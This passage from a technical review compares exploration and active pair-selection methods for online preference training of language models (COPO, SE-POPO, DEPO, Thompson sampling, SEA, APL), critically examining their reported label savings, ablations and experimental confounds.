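The implementation may lose this advantage. Bai and colleagues generate one response per prompt at temperature zero, so the model always picks its most likely next word. They describe a deterministic model as the extreme case in which new rounds add no coverage. If the loss estimates the bonus from these stored responses, it also has no second response to the same prompt to compare with the first. In that case, the bonus makes the one response the model already favors for each prompt more likely, with extra weight on prompts where that response looks unusual.

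### COPO's lead is there from the first round

The experiments repeat SELM's setup, with the same two starting models, the same prompts and PairRM as the labeller. After three rounds, COPO reached an LC win rate of 26.91% on Zephyr, 4.72 points above plain DPO and 2.66 above SELM. The 27.21% that Bai and colleagues emphasize for Zephyr is from the second round. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, COPO reached 35.54% after three rounds, 2.37 points above DPO and 0.87 above SELM. COPO also scored higher than DPO on MT-Bench, by 0.33 points on Zephyr and 0.14 on Llama-3.

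COPO was not tested under the same conditions as DPO and SELM. The DPO and SELM scores are identical to the ones Zhang and colleagues published, down to the average response lengths, and come from training all of the model's weights. COPO used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Bai and colleagues chose LoRA to save computation and present the result as a success achieved with less of it. However, this comparison doesn't show how plain DPO would have done with LoRA and temperature-zero sampling.

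The scores by round suggest that the difference in setup matters. The table shows the COPO arm's lead over the corresponding arm without the bonus. The last row replaces DPO with KTO, a loss that needs only a good-or-bad label for each response.

| Experiment | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | +5.90 | +5.09 | +4.72 |
| Llama-3 | +2.79 | +0.39 | +2.37 |
| Llama-3, 20% of the data | +1.72 | +2.13 | +3.64 |
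| KTO instead of DPO | +2.13 | +1.44 | +1.20 |

A first-round lead can't come from exploration, and COPO already had all of its final lead on Zephyr after the first round. In later rounds, plain DPO gained more than COPO on both Zephyr (1.66 points versus 0.48) and Llama-3 (2.28 versus 1.86). SELM's lead appeared late, so it looks more like the result of exploration than COPO's does in these two experiments.

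The test with 20% of the data is the exception. Bai and colleagues ran it to see whether exploration matters more when the initial data cover less. COPO's lead grew every round, as it should if better data accumulate. This test is the best evidence for COPO, although it includes a 1.72-point lead that exploration can't explain, and each arm appears to be a single run.

The ablation of COPO's bonus weight $\alpha$ on Llama-3 does not include a run at zero. Final LC win rates were 33.76% at 0.01, 35.54% at 0.1 and 34.82% at 0.5. After round one, the run at 0.01 already scored 2.0 points above the published DPO result, probably more because of the setup than the bonus. Raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 added 1.78 points to the final win rate, which is the closest available measurement of the bonus's effect within one setup. Bai and colleagues used 0.01 on Zephyr, where the reported gain is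 twice as large.

Changing the labeller had a much larger effect than any of these weights. With ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, SELM rose from 34.67% to 39.21% and COPO from 35.54% to 41.78%. COPO's lead over SELM grew from 0.87 to 2.57 points. Bai and colleagues suggest that a model that generates more varied responses needs a more accurate labeller. This is plausible, but they don't report plain DPO with the new labeller.

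COPO also kept more of Zephyr's mathematical ability than plain DPO did. Its final GSM8K score of 47.0% was almost unchanged from before the online rounds and 3.8 points above DPO's. LoRA tends to disturb existing abilities less than full training does, so this difference needn't come from the bonus either. A smaller concern is that COPO's answers on Zephyr grew 5% longer in the last round, and its LC win rate fell slightly while its raw win rate rose. Bai and colleagues think the bonus may encourage longer responses because they look new.

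### Why SE-POPO replaces the opponent

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, address a different problem, the exponential dependence on the reward range $R_{\max}$ in XPO's guarantee. They trace it to comparisons that one response almost always wins. For example, two responses that are 5 and 6 reward units better than the reference model's both beat it more than 99% of the time, so telling their win rates apart reliably takes roughly 8,000 labels. When the two are compared directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 35 labels are enough to identify it reliably.

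SE-POPO therefore measures exploration in win probability. Its bonus is the predicted chance that the new model beats a "sampler", the model that supplies the second response in each pair:

$$\alpha\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi_{\mathrm{sam}}}\big[\sigma(h(y) - h(y'))\big]$$

Here $h$ is the implicit reward from the DPO loss. However optimistic it becomes, the bonus can't exceed $\alpha$. On its own it only teaches the model to beat the sampler, which is of little use if the sampler is weak. The algorithm gets round this by training in stages:

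1. Use the reference model as the first sampler.
2. Train for a fixed number of comparisons against that sampler, with the bonus.
3. Make the resulting model the new sampler and start training again, about $R_{\max}$ times in all.

Even when the sampler is poor, the next model can improve on it by a constant amount of reward, so the sampler eventually comes within about one unit of reward of the best response. Chen and colleagues prove that from then on, a shortfall in reward is at most $20R_{\max}$ times the shortfall in win probability, where $R_{\max}$ is the reward range. This removes the exponential dependence on $R_{\max}$. The total number of labels grows as $d R_{\max}^7/\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of features that determine preferences and $\varepsilon$ is the target error. For a reward range of 3, $R_{\max}^7$ is 2,187, compared with 163,000 for the corresponding factor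 in XPO's bound, though both bounds omit constant factors.

The guarantee holds only if $\beta$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of comparisons per stage. The experiments use $\beta = 0.1$, well outside this condition, since $1/\sqrt{T}$ is about 0.007 for 20,000 comparisons.

The experiments also simplify the bonus. Computing it exactly would require sampling new responses throughout training, which Chen and colleagues found extremely slow, and an approximation that reweights stored samples performed very poorly. They drop the term for the new response and keep

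$$\alpha\; \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\mathrm{sam}}}\big[\sigma(-h(y'))\big]$$

They prove that this changes the bonus little when $\beta$ is small. The remaining bonus makes the sampler's responses less likely, much as XPO's does. The main difference is that its effect weakens as a response's implicit reward falls. At an implicit reward of −4, the effect is 7% of its initial strength, whereas the effect of XPO's log-likelihood term stays constant.

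### What SE-POPO's bonus and sampler each contribute

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-SFT for three rounds on the *RLHF Workflow* pipeline. In practice, the newest model generates both responses in each pair, as it also does in the DPO and XPO arms. Their plain DPO arm is the same code with $\alpha = 0$. The table therefore shows the effect of the bonus alone.

They report win rates, with the training oracle as the judge, on held-out prompts from the training distribution (the domain-specific setting) and on the AlpacaEval prompts (the general setting). The official AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark uses its own judge.

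| Method, after round 3 | Domain-specific | General | AlpacaEval 2.0, LC | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 72.37 | 91.30 | 36.10 | 2,257 |
| XPO | 73.01 | 91.80 | 38.23 | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO | 73.33 | 92.42 | 40.12 | 2,358 |

SE-POPO beat plain DPO by 0.96 points in the domain-specific setting, 1.12 in the general setting and 4.02 on AlpacaEval. It beat XPO by 0.32, 0.62 and 1.89 points, respectively.

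The largest gain is the least reliable, because Chen and colleagues tried five initial bonus weights and chose the one that performed best on AlpacaEval, while plain DPO had no such weight to tune. They also argue that benchmarks offer little insight into how well a method works in practice when the judge differs from the one used in training. On the measure they prefer, the bonus adds about one point, and they report no repeated runs to show how much scores vary by chance.

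The domain-specific gains do appear when one would expect them from exploration. SE-POPO led DPO by only 0.14 points after the first round, then by 1.65 after the second. As in the original XPO experiment, the third round had no bonus, so the 0.96-point lead that remained after it must come from the earlier rounds. In the general setting, SE-POPO already led by 1.87 points after the first round, when its responses were also 9% longer. Chen and colleagues expect the simplified bonus to lengthen responses, because lowering the likelihood of the sampler's text favors longer answers, and they suspect that the full version would counteract this.

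Nine academic benchmarks show no overall gain. The final averages are 58.97% for SE-POPO, 59.01% for plain DPO and 59.12% for XPO.

Chen and colleagues gave XPO's bonus an initial weight of 0.001, 100 times the weight in the original test by Xie and colleagues. XPO's gain on AlpacaEval was still 2.13 points, close to the original 2.02. SE-POPO's bonus initially pushes 2.5 times as hard as XPO's does at this weight, and one twentieth as hard as the DPO loss. But at the start of each round the sampler, the reference and the current model are all the same, so the bonus's average gradient is zero, as in SELM.

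A separate ablation tests the sampler with no bonus at all. One plain DPO arm drew both responses from the current model, and the other drew one from the current model and one from the initial model. After two rounds, their win rates were 86.95% and 86.83%. After three rounds, they were 91.24% and 89.44%, a difference of 1.80 points in favor of using the current model for both. (The average rewards printed for round three seem to have changed places, since the main results give plain DPO the value that appears beside the mixed sampler.)

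The choice of sampler thus mattered more than the bonus in the general setting, 1.80 points against 1.12. This fits the argument about lopsided comparisons. Ordinary online DPO already draws both responses from the current model, however, so the sampler gives SE-POPO no advantage over it. The ablation does count against the version of XPO in the theory, which draws its second response from the reference model.

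### DEPO's covariance radius and its approximation

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (DEPO) combines SE-POPO's win-probability bonus with the elliptical radius. The theoretical version of DEPO adds the radius $b$ inside the sigmoid, $\sigma(h(y) - h(y') + b)$, which raises the predicted win rate for pairs unlike those already labelled.

DEPO computes features for each response by averaging a frozen language model's last-layer hidden states over the response's words. It then compresses the average to 512 numbers with a fixed random projection and subtracts the mean for the prompt. The pair's feature vector $\psi$ is the difference between the two responses' vectors.

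The width that the theory prescribes is awkward to compute, so DEPO sets $\gamma$ to a constant $c_b$ divided by the median radius of past comparisons. With the default $c_b = 0.02$, a typical pair gets a bonus of 0.02 reward units, which changes a win probability by at most half a percentage point. If the median radius were 0.1 in the example above, the bonus would be 0.02 for detail and 0.10 for the clarifying question. The bonus still ranks pairs by novelty, but dividing by the median keeps its typical size constant as labels accumulate, whereas a confidence margin should shrink.

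Like SE-POPO, DEPO avoids sampling during training by evaluating its bonus on stored pairs. The practical bonus is

$$\alpha \sum_s \sigma\big(h(y'_s) + b_s\big)$$

where $y'_s$ is the sampler's response in pair $s$. This simplification removes most of the radius's influence. In the full bonus, the model can collect more by shifting probability towards responses with a large $b$. In the sum, the pairs are fixed and $b_s$ is a constant, so it affects training only through the slope of the sigmoid. That slope is largest at zero. For a response whose likelihood hasn't changed, a pair with five times the typical uncertainty gets a push about 0.2% weaker than a typical pair. The formula also has the opposite sign from SE-POPO's simplified bonus, so it makes the sampler's responses more likely. The code may differ from the printed formula, but if it doesn't, the experiments hardly test the idea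 of exploring where data are scarce.

DEPO's regret bound is also no stronger than existing ones. Its exploration term is of order $\sqrt{dT/\gamma_0}$ when the collected features vary by at least $\gamma_0$ in every direction, and of order $d\sqrt{T}$ without that condition. Apart from logarithms, the first expression is never smaller than the second, although the paper presents it as an improvement. This is because the paper assumes that feature vectors have length at most one, so the variation over all $d$ directions sums to at most one and $\gamma_0$ can't exceed $1/d$. Both bounds also include a factor exponential in the reward scale, a dependence that SE-POPO removes.

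### DEPO's results and ablations

DEPO uses the same base model, oracle, prompts and two evaluation settings as SE-POPO. After three rounds, it reached 74.1% in the domain-specific setting, 92.8% in the general setting and an LC win rate of 41.56% on AlpacaEval. The table gives DEPO's lead in points over each baseline.

| Baseline | Domain-specific | General | AlpacaEval 2.0, LC |
|---|---|---|---|
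| Plain DPO | +1.6 | +1.6 | +5.42 |
| XPO | +1.2 | +1.2 | +3.33 |
| SE-POPO | +0.9 | +0.4 | +1.43 |

The scores have margins of 0.35 to 0.71 points, but the paper doesn't explain what the margins measure or how many runs they summarize. The baseline averages are within 0.2 points of the scores that Chen and colleagues published for single runs, and XPO's AlpacaEval score is the same to two decimal places. Independent runs with this much spread would usually differ more. The baseline scores probably come at least partly from the published numbers. If so, the margins don't show how much matched training runs vary.

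The KL coefficient may also differ between the arms. DEPO's main results use $\beta = 0.03$, and Chen and colleagues used 0.1. When DEPO used 0.1, its win rate in the general setting was 92.3%, slightly below SE-POPO's 92.4%. Its lead over plain DPO shrank to 1.1 points, and on GSM8K it scored 77.28% to DPO's 77.38%. At $\beta = 0.01$ it reached 92.1% in the general setting. A bonus should help more at a small $\beta$, but testing that would require a plain DPO arm at each value, which the ablation lacks. The ablation also changes $\alpha$ along with $\beta$ to keep $\alpha\beta$ constant.

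The ablation of the exploration weight doesn't include zero, although the paper describes the effect of "increasing $\alpha$ from zero". The default is $\sqrt{T}$, and the smallest value tested is a tenth of that.

| Exploration weight | Domain-specific | General |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the default | 72.2 | 90.2 |
| Default | 74.1 | 92.8 |
| Twice the default | 72.4 | 89.6 |
| Plain DPO, from the main comparison | 72.5 | 91.2 |

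With a small bonus weight, DEPO should behave almost like plain DPO, yet it scored 0.3 points lower in one setting and 1.0 lower in the other. Average rewards differ more. In the domain-specific setting, DEPO with the small weight averaged −3.89 and plain DPO averaged −2.36. The DEPO setup may be worse than the DPO baseline when the bonus is off, which would make the bonus's true effect larger than the table of leads suggests. It could also be that a weak bonus does harm, or that the runs are noisy. A run with the bonus weight set to zero would have helped distinguish these explanations.

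The paper compares bonus scales $c_b$ of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.1 by an "effective comparison ratio" during training. The ratio improved from round to round for all three, and 0.02 did best. The comparison doesn't include win rates, so it provides little evidence about final quality.

In the sampler ablation, the win rate after three rounds was 92.5% when both responses came from the current model and 91.7% when one came from the initial model. The ablation by Chen and colleagues also favored drawing both from the current model. However, the two average rewards reported for the mixed sampler, −4.09 and −2.63, are identical to values in their experiment on plain DPO, so it is doubtful that these rewards were measured on DEPO.

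The DEPO paper also examines the collected data directly, which is the right test of whether a bonus broadens exploration. It reports that the pairs' effective dimension, a measure of how evenly the features vary, was 81% of the maximum for DEPO and 73% for plain DPO, and that the ten strongest directions held 59% of the variation for DEPO and 69% for DPO. By the paper's definitions, these two results can't both be right. If ten directions hold 59% of the variation, the effective dimension is at most 29, or 6% of the 512 available. DEPO may still have collected more varied data than DPO, but these figures can't establish that.

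A final experiment replaced the preference model with program tests. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct wrote two programs for each LiveCodeBench problem, and the one that passed more test cases won. DEPO solved 62.5% of easy problems, 18.8% of medium ones and 9.7% of hard ones, compared with 57.6%, 14.5% and 8.7% for plain DPO. The gains are substantial on easy and medium problems, at 4.9 and 4.3 points, but only 1.0 point on hard problems, where correct programs are rare and exploration ought to matter most.

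### Labels and added computation

None of the three methods uses more labels than the plain DPO arm it is compared with. The totals below assume about 20,000 prompts in each of three rounds, as in the pipelines the methods build on.

| Method | Labels | Computation added to plain DPO | Arm with zero bonus in the same setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPO | Up to three judgements for each of about 61,000 prompts, to rank one fresh and two stored responses | Hidden states for the fresh responses, and a network with about 132,000 weights | None for DPO |
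| SE-POPO | About 60,000, one per pair | One extra loss term on a stored response | Yes |
| DEPO | About 60,000, one per pair | Hidden states for both responses, and updates to a 512 × 512 matrix | None in the ablation |

After each comparison, DEPO uses a formula to update its existing matrix inverse instead of computing a new one. The update takes on the order of 260,000 operations, compared with about 134 million for a fresh inversion. Both are trivial next to running an 8-billion-parameter model, so the main overhead of DEPO and COPO is reading the hidden states.

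COPO's test with 20% of the data gives a rough estimate of how many labels a bonus saves. COPO scored 31.80% after three rounds on about 12,000 prompts in total, while plain DPO scored 30.89% after the first round of the full experiment, which used about 20,000 prompts. Taken at face value, that is a saving of at least 40%. But plain DPO with all its data reached 33.91% after two rounds, higher than any COPO score on the small dataset, and part of COPO's score comes from a lead it already had before exploration could affect the data.

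## Choosing which responses to label: gains measured in preference labels

A learner can explore by choosing which of its responses the oracle compares, rather than by adding a bonus to the loss. The natural measure of success is the number of labels a method needs to reach a given win rate. Published reductions in that number range from twofold to more than tenfold. The tenfold figures come from comparisons with learners trained only on the starting model's responses, so they may include much of the benefit of fresh data. In the largest direct test, a rule that needs less compute and no model of uncertainty mostly did worse than random choice.

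### Labels, oracle calls and generated responses

Selection reduces the number of labels needed but requires generating more responses. Oracle calls are counted separately from labels and responses because a reward model scores one response at a time, whereas a person compares two. For a run that trains on 60,000 pairs, each for a different prompt, the table shows how many labels, generated responses and oracle calls four ways of choosing those pairs would require.

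| Way of choosing pairs | Responses generated | Labels, if people compare pairs | Oracle calls, if a reward model scores responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random responses per prompt | 120,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Best and worst of 8, as ranked by the oracle | 480,000 | 600,000 | 480,000 |
| Two of 20, picked by the learner's own reward model | 1,200,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Two responses to each of 240,000 prompts, with the learner keeping a quarter of the pairs | 480,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |

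A reward model used as the oracle can rank eight responses with little compute, but ranking them takes a person much more work. Someone with consistent preferences can find the best and worst of eight in ten comparisons: four between separate pairs, three among the winners and three among the losers. At that rate, a budget of 60,000 human labels would cover only 6,000 prompts.

Best-and-worst selection is still a useful alternative to explicit exploration because it is simple. In the XPO experiment, Xie and colleagues also evaluated the final *RLHF Workflow* model, which was trained on best-and-worst pairs. It scored 31.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 29.35% for XPO, and 23.1% on Arena-Hard, compared with 27.2% for XPO. It scored 4.4 points higher than plain DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 1.8 points lower on Arena-Hard, but used four times as many generated responses and oracle scores. The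 model came from a separate training effort, so other settings may differ too.

As with SELM's comparison against DPO on twice the data, the size of a label saving depends on how quickly the baseline improves with more labels. Suppose a model trained on random pairs loses 30% of its comparisons, and a selection rule cuts this to 27% with the same number of labels. If doubling the labels would also cut the baseline's losses to 27%, the rule has saved half the labels. If each doubling would cut losses by only 3%, from 30% to 29.1% the first time, the baseline would need about eleven times as many labels to reach 27%. A large saving can therefore come from a good rule or from a baseline that has nearly stopped improving.

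### Thompson sampling with an epistemic reward model

To pick informative pairs, a learner needs to estimate which rewards are still uncertain given the labels it has. An ordinary reward model gives each response a single score, with no measure of uncertainty. An epistemic reward model gives a range of plausible scores, usually from an ensemble of small networks, or "heads", on top of a shared language model. All the heads train on the same labels but start from different random weights. Their scores converge for responses like those in the data and continue to differ for others. A penalty for moving away from the starting weights keeps the heads from becoming too similar.

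Epistemic uncertainty is the part that more labels could remove, unlike disagreement between raters, which persists however many labels the learner collects. An epistemic neural network is the general form of this design. It takes an index as an additional input, and changing the index changes which plausible reward function it computes.

Thompson sampling draws one plausible reward function at random and acts as if it were correct. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, use a double version to choose a pair:

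1. Sample a set of candidate responses to the prompt from the language model.
2. Draw one head at random and take the candidate that it scores highest.
3. Draw a head again and take its favorite. If this is the same response, keep drawing, and after 30 failed attempts pick a response at random.
4. Send the two responses to the oracle, add the label to the data and update all the heads.

A response's chance of selection therefore depends on how many heads rank it first. Early on, the heads disagree, so the pairs are varied. As labels accumulate, the choice narrows to responses that could still be the best.

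The main alternative, which Dwaracherla and colleagues call infomax, computes each head's predicted win probability for every pair and chooses the pair where these predictions vary most. The difference between the rules is clearest with a small example. Suppose an ensemble of four heads gives four candidates these rewards:

| Response | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
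| B | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| C | −1 | −3 | −3 | −1 |
| D | −3 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

Every head ranks A or B first, so double Thompson sampling will almost always compare A with B. Infomax compares C with D because the variance in the heads' predictions is about ten times larger for that pair. The predicted chance that C beats D is 88% under two heads and 12% under the other two, while the chance that A beats B is either 62% or 38%. But all four heads rate C and D as poor responses, so finding out which is worse does little to improve the model. Random selection would compare A with B one time in six.

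### A tenfold saving with a fixed language model

Dwaracherla and colleagues tested these rules using the labels to train only the reward model, not the language model. Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 candidate responses for each prompt. To answer a test prompt, the system generated another 100 responses and returned the one with the highest estimated reward. Keeping the language model fixed avoids the instabilities of reinforcement learning, but it limits the system to responses that Gemini Nano already writes fairly often.

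A much larger reward model, based on Gemini Pro, stood in for human raters. It computed a win probability for each pair of responses and drew the label at random according to that probability, so two labels for the same pair agreed only about 62% of the time. The learning curves show the win rate against Gemini Nano on 2,048 held-out prompts, averaged over five random seeds.

Passive exploration improved more slowly than the active rules. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, which finished highest. This would fit the four-response example if infomax kept using labels on responses it already rated poorly. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to reach the level that passive exploration reached with 30,000.

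Saving those 27,000 labels required generating more responses. Choosing from 100 candidates for each of 3,000 labels takes 300,000 responses, whereas passive exploration generates 60,000 for its 30,000 pairs. That is about nine extra responses per label saved, which is well worth it if a person provides the labels but may not be if a reward model does.

The tenfold figure also overstates how much exploration adds to plain online training. Because the language model never changes, the passive arm learns entirely from the starting model's responses, much like an offline arm. Boltzmann exploration, as Dwaracherla and colleagues call it, is a better stand-in for plain online training. It uses an ordinary reward model, without an ensemble, and draws two of the 100 candidates with probability proportional to $\exp(r/\tau)$, where $r$ is the estimated reward and $\tau$ is a temperature. Apart from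 using a limited number of candidates and never drawing the same one twice, this samples from the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, with $\tau$ in place of $\beta$.

Double Thompson sampling also beat Boltzmann exploration, by a margin that Dwaracherla and colleagues call dramatic, although they report the tenfold saving only relative to passive exploration. The comparison is fair to Boltzmann exploration because they tried eight temperatures and found that nearly greedy choices worked best. They also checked whether the ensemble was simply a better reward model. After 40,000 labels, it predicted individual labels about as well as the single model did, but it was better at predicting several labels jointly, which tests how well a model represents its uncertainty. This supports the view that exploration produced the gain.

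Dwaracherla and colleagues expect the advantage to grow with scale, because the percentage of labels saved rose with the target win rate. But all their curves appear to level off, probably because the reward heads are small. If two curves level off at different win rates, the ratio of labels needed to reach a target grows without limit as the target approaches the lower plateau, even if the gap in win rate stays constant.

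### SEA: selecting pairs while the model learns

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, extend Thompson sampling to a language model that trains on the labels as they arrive. Their method, SEA, repeats the following steps:

1. Sample 20 responses to each prompt from the current model.
2. Draw one of 20 reward heads at random and take its favorite response.
3. Choose as the second response the one whose predicted result against the first varies most across the heads.
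4. Get a label from the oracle, then update both the reward heads and the language model.

Step 3 assumes that the labels come from paid annotators, who lose nothing by reading a poor response. If the labels come from users of a live service, both responses should be good, so SEA draws another head and picks the response that head scores highest, as in double Thompson sampling. In the four-response example, both versions would compare A with B. The annotator version combines the two earlier rules, since one response must be a contender and the other must be informative to compare with it.

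SEA also creates some labels itself. After the first 1,000 samples, a randomly drawn head replaces the oracle for about 30% of the training pairs. These artificial labels train only the language model and do not count against the label budget, so the language model trains on about 43% more pairs than the oracle labels. Any saving from SEA comes partly from this additional training.

Liu and colleagues used the TL;DR summarization task, with 50,000 prompts and at most 50,000 oracle labels. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, updating each after every batch of 128 pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model served as both oracle and judge. They ran each experiment with three random seeds and repeated it with three losses: DPO, IPO (which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error) and SLiC (which uses a hinge loss).

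In the reported experiments, SEA outperformed passive online training for every model size and loss. With DPO, it needed between a fifth and a half as many labels to reach the same win rates. The baseline draws fresh responses from the current model, so this saving is better evidence for exploration than the tenfold figure from the fixed language model. The gain was much larger with DPO than with IPO or SLiC, so it depends on the training loss as well as the selection rule.

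The experiment also independently tests XPO, with repeated runs. XPO finished slightly above passive online DPO at 1 billion parameters and below it at the two larger sizes. Liu and colleagues used the settings recommended by XPO's developers, who had tuned them for three large rounds, whereas this experiment made several hundred small updates. The result also depended on the labeller. When GPT-4o-mini replaced the reward model at the smallest size, XPO finished above passive online DPO. SEA was the most efficient method with both labellers.

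An ablation with DPO at 1 billion parameters separates SEA's components. Choosing pairs with the ensemble beat choosing random pairs from the current model, and adding artificial labels improved results further. The ranking was the same when the system answered each test prompt with whichever of several samples the ensemble scored highest. A version with a fixed language model, like that of Dwaracherla and colleagues, stopped improving once its reward model had converged. Selection and online updates therefore each contributed, but Liu and colleagues show the differences only as learning curves and don't calculate how many labels each component saved.

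Liu and colleagues also compared three selection rules. The annotator version of SEA produced the best final model, ahead of selecting by uncertainty alone, which resembles infomax. The version for live users gave the best responses during training but produced a weaker final model. They suggest that its two responses are too similar in quality, so comparing them produces only a small gradient in the DPO loss.

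Under this explanation, SEA's gain may come partly from the contrast between the two responses. The first is usually among the best of 20 and the second may be clearly worse, so the pair could teach DPO more than a random pair would, even if the oracle's answer was predictable. A useful control would have the oracle compare the responses with the highest and lowest average reward across the ensemble. This best-and-worst selection would use the learner's own reward model, so it would need no additional labels. None of the seven variants in the ablation does this.

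### Exploration and online updates in the 2026 study

Van Roy's group at Google DeepMind, which also ran the study with Gemini Nano, later tested exploration on a model that learns. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human choices. They compared four arms:

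| Arm | Source of the responses | Pair sent to the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Two random responses |
| Periodic | A model retrained after every 25,600 labels | Two random responses |
| Online | The current model, updated after every 64 labels | Two random responses out of 16 |
| Exploring | The current model, updated after every 64 labels | The pair out of 16 with the most variable prediction across 100 heads |

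The exploring arm needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the offline arm with 200,000. But the two arms differ in more than exploration. The online and exploring arms both learn from fresh responses and train the policy on eight ordered response pairs per label, compared with two in the offline arm. They also add a small positive constant to the training signal for every response, which Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. Earlier online versions improved and then collapsed, and the nudge prevents this.

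The difference between the online and exploring arms is a much better measure of exploration. Both arms generate the same number of responses, use the same nudge and train the main reward estimate in the same way. The exploring arm has a larger reward head, but Asghari and colleagues found that a larger head didn't help the other arms. They plot both learning curves and conclude that online learning and exploration each bring enormous gains, but they don't quantify the gap between the two arms. At a given win rate, the label savings from exploration and from the other changes multiply. If exploration reduced the labels needed by a factor of two to five, as in SEA, the other changes would also account for a factor of two to five.

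The periodic arm can't help divide up the tenfold saving because it first retrains at 25,600 labels. At 20,000 labels, it is still learning only from the starting model, like the offline arm.

The number of generated responses is less of a concern than in the earlier study, because the exploring arm saves labels without generating more responses overall. It generates 16 responses to each labelled prompt and 16 more to another prompt for policy training, or 640,000 responses for 20,000 labels. The offline arm generates two responses per label for its data and two more per prompt when it trains the policy, or about 800,000 responses for 200,000 labels.

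Random pairs can waste labels on two versions of the same answer. In one example from the study, the prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative. Among 16 responses, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." A rater's choice between the first two reveals little beyond a preference in wording. A simple filter for near-duplicates might capture some of the benefit of choosing informative pairs without an ensemble, but the study did not test one.

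The exploring arm uses infomax, which did worse than double Thompson sampling in the group's earlier study and worse than SEA's rule in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Asghari and colleagues don't include a Thompson sampling arm. Infomax may do better here because the language model learns to stop writing poor responses, so fewer labels go to candidates like C and D. If so, infomax's weakness would mainly affect systems with a fixed language model. Asghari and colleagues also report no repeated runs, and the reward model that supplied the labels also scored the final models.

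Asghari and colleagues also predict that the saving will reach a thousandfold, with one million labels matching one billion in the offline arm. They obtain this by fitting each learning curve with

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $w$ is the win rate, $n$ is the number of labels, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The offline data end at 200,000 labels, so the prediction extends that curve by a factor of 5,000. It is also very sensitive to the exponents. For the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at one million, the exploring arm's $b$ must be about 2.2 times the offline arm's. If the true ratio were 1.9, the saving at one million labels would be about 340-fold. The measured tenfold saving is far better supported than either of these numbers.

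### Selecting prompts and pairs without an ensemble

Ensembles and Thompson sampling add a reward model to DPO, which was designed to avoid one. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, rely instead on quantities that DPO already provides. Their method, active preference learning (APL), works in two stages:

1. Rank a large batch of prompts by the entropy of the model's responses, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many different answers. Keep the top prompts.
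2. Generate two responses to each remaining prompt and label the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward.

The second stage is the reverse of infomax, because it labels the pairs that the model ranks most confidently. Muldrew and colleagues argue that DPO learns most from its confident mistakes. When the implicit reward gap is 3, DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.95 if the oracle disagrees with the model's ranking and 0.05 if it agrees. A pair with no gap always has a weight of 0.5. If the model ranks 80% of the pairs with a gap of 3 correctly, their average weight is 0.23, less than half the weight of a pair with no gap. By this measure, choosing pairs with large gaps helps only when the model's confident rankings are wrong more often than right. Large gaps may have another benefit, because the two responses are unlikely to be near-duplicates.

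The entropy stage has its own bias toward prompts that call for long answers, because Muldrew and colleagues compute entropy by adding up the log-probabilities of all the words in a response. If the test prompts call for shorter answers, the selected data may represent them less well than a random sample would.

Muldrew and colleagues tested APL on models with about 1 billion parameters, with GPT-4 labeling the preferences. GPT-4 gave the same label twice for more than 90% of pairs, compared with about 60% for GPT-3.5. APL raised the average win rate by 1% to 6% over random selection. The team retrained the model from its starting weights after each new batch of labels. This makes sense when labels cost much more than computation, but it differs from ordinary online DPO.

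*Random Is Hard to Beat* tests essentially the same two-stage rule in online DPO. The active and random arms use the same prompts, label budget and number of updates, with about 10,000 pairs per run and three seeds per arm. The experiments cover four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, trained for harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and labeller, and APL in the other 10. The table groups these results by labeller, and negative differences favor random selection.

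| Labeller | Combinations | APL ahead | Average difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano | 6 | 0 | −7.6 |
| Skywork, a strong 8-billion-parameter reward model | 9 | 5 | +0.5 |
| DeBERTa, a small and weaker reward model | 9 | 2 | −4.5 |
| Beaver, a reward model for safety | 3 | 3 | +7.5 |

With GPT-5 models as labellers, APL did clearly worse than random selection, although the paper describes its advantage as negligible. The largest gap was for Qwen3-1.7B, which won 66.4% of comparisons with its starting model after APL and 85.1% after random selection, with a standard deviation across seeds of about one point in each arm. When GPT-5 labelled general instructions for Qwen2.5-7B, the trained model beat its starting model in 54.7% of comparisons after random selection and 49.0% after APL, so APL training did not improve it.

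APL's large gains came in harmlessness training, where it led by 18 to 23 points in three combinations. In those three, the random arm varied enormously between seeds and lost about 10 points of accuracy on standard benchmarks, so at least one random run in each had probably collapsed. Excluding the eight combinations where either arm's standard deviation exceeded 10 points leaves 19. Random selection led in 16 of these, and APL led in the other three by at most 2 points. Averaged over all 19, random selection was 6 points ahead.

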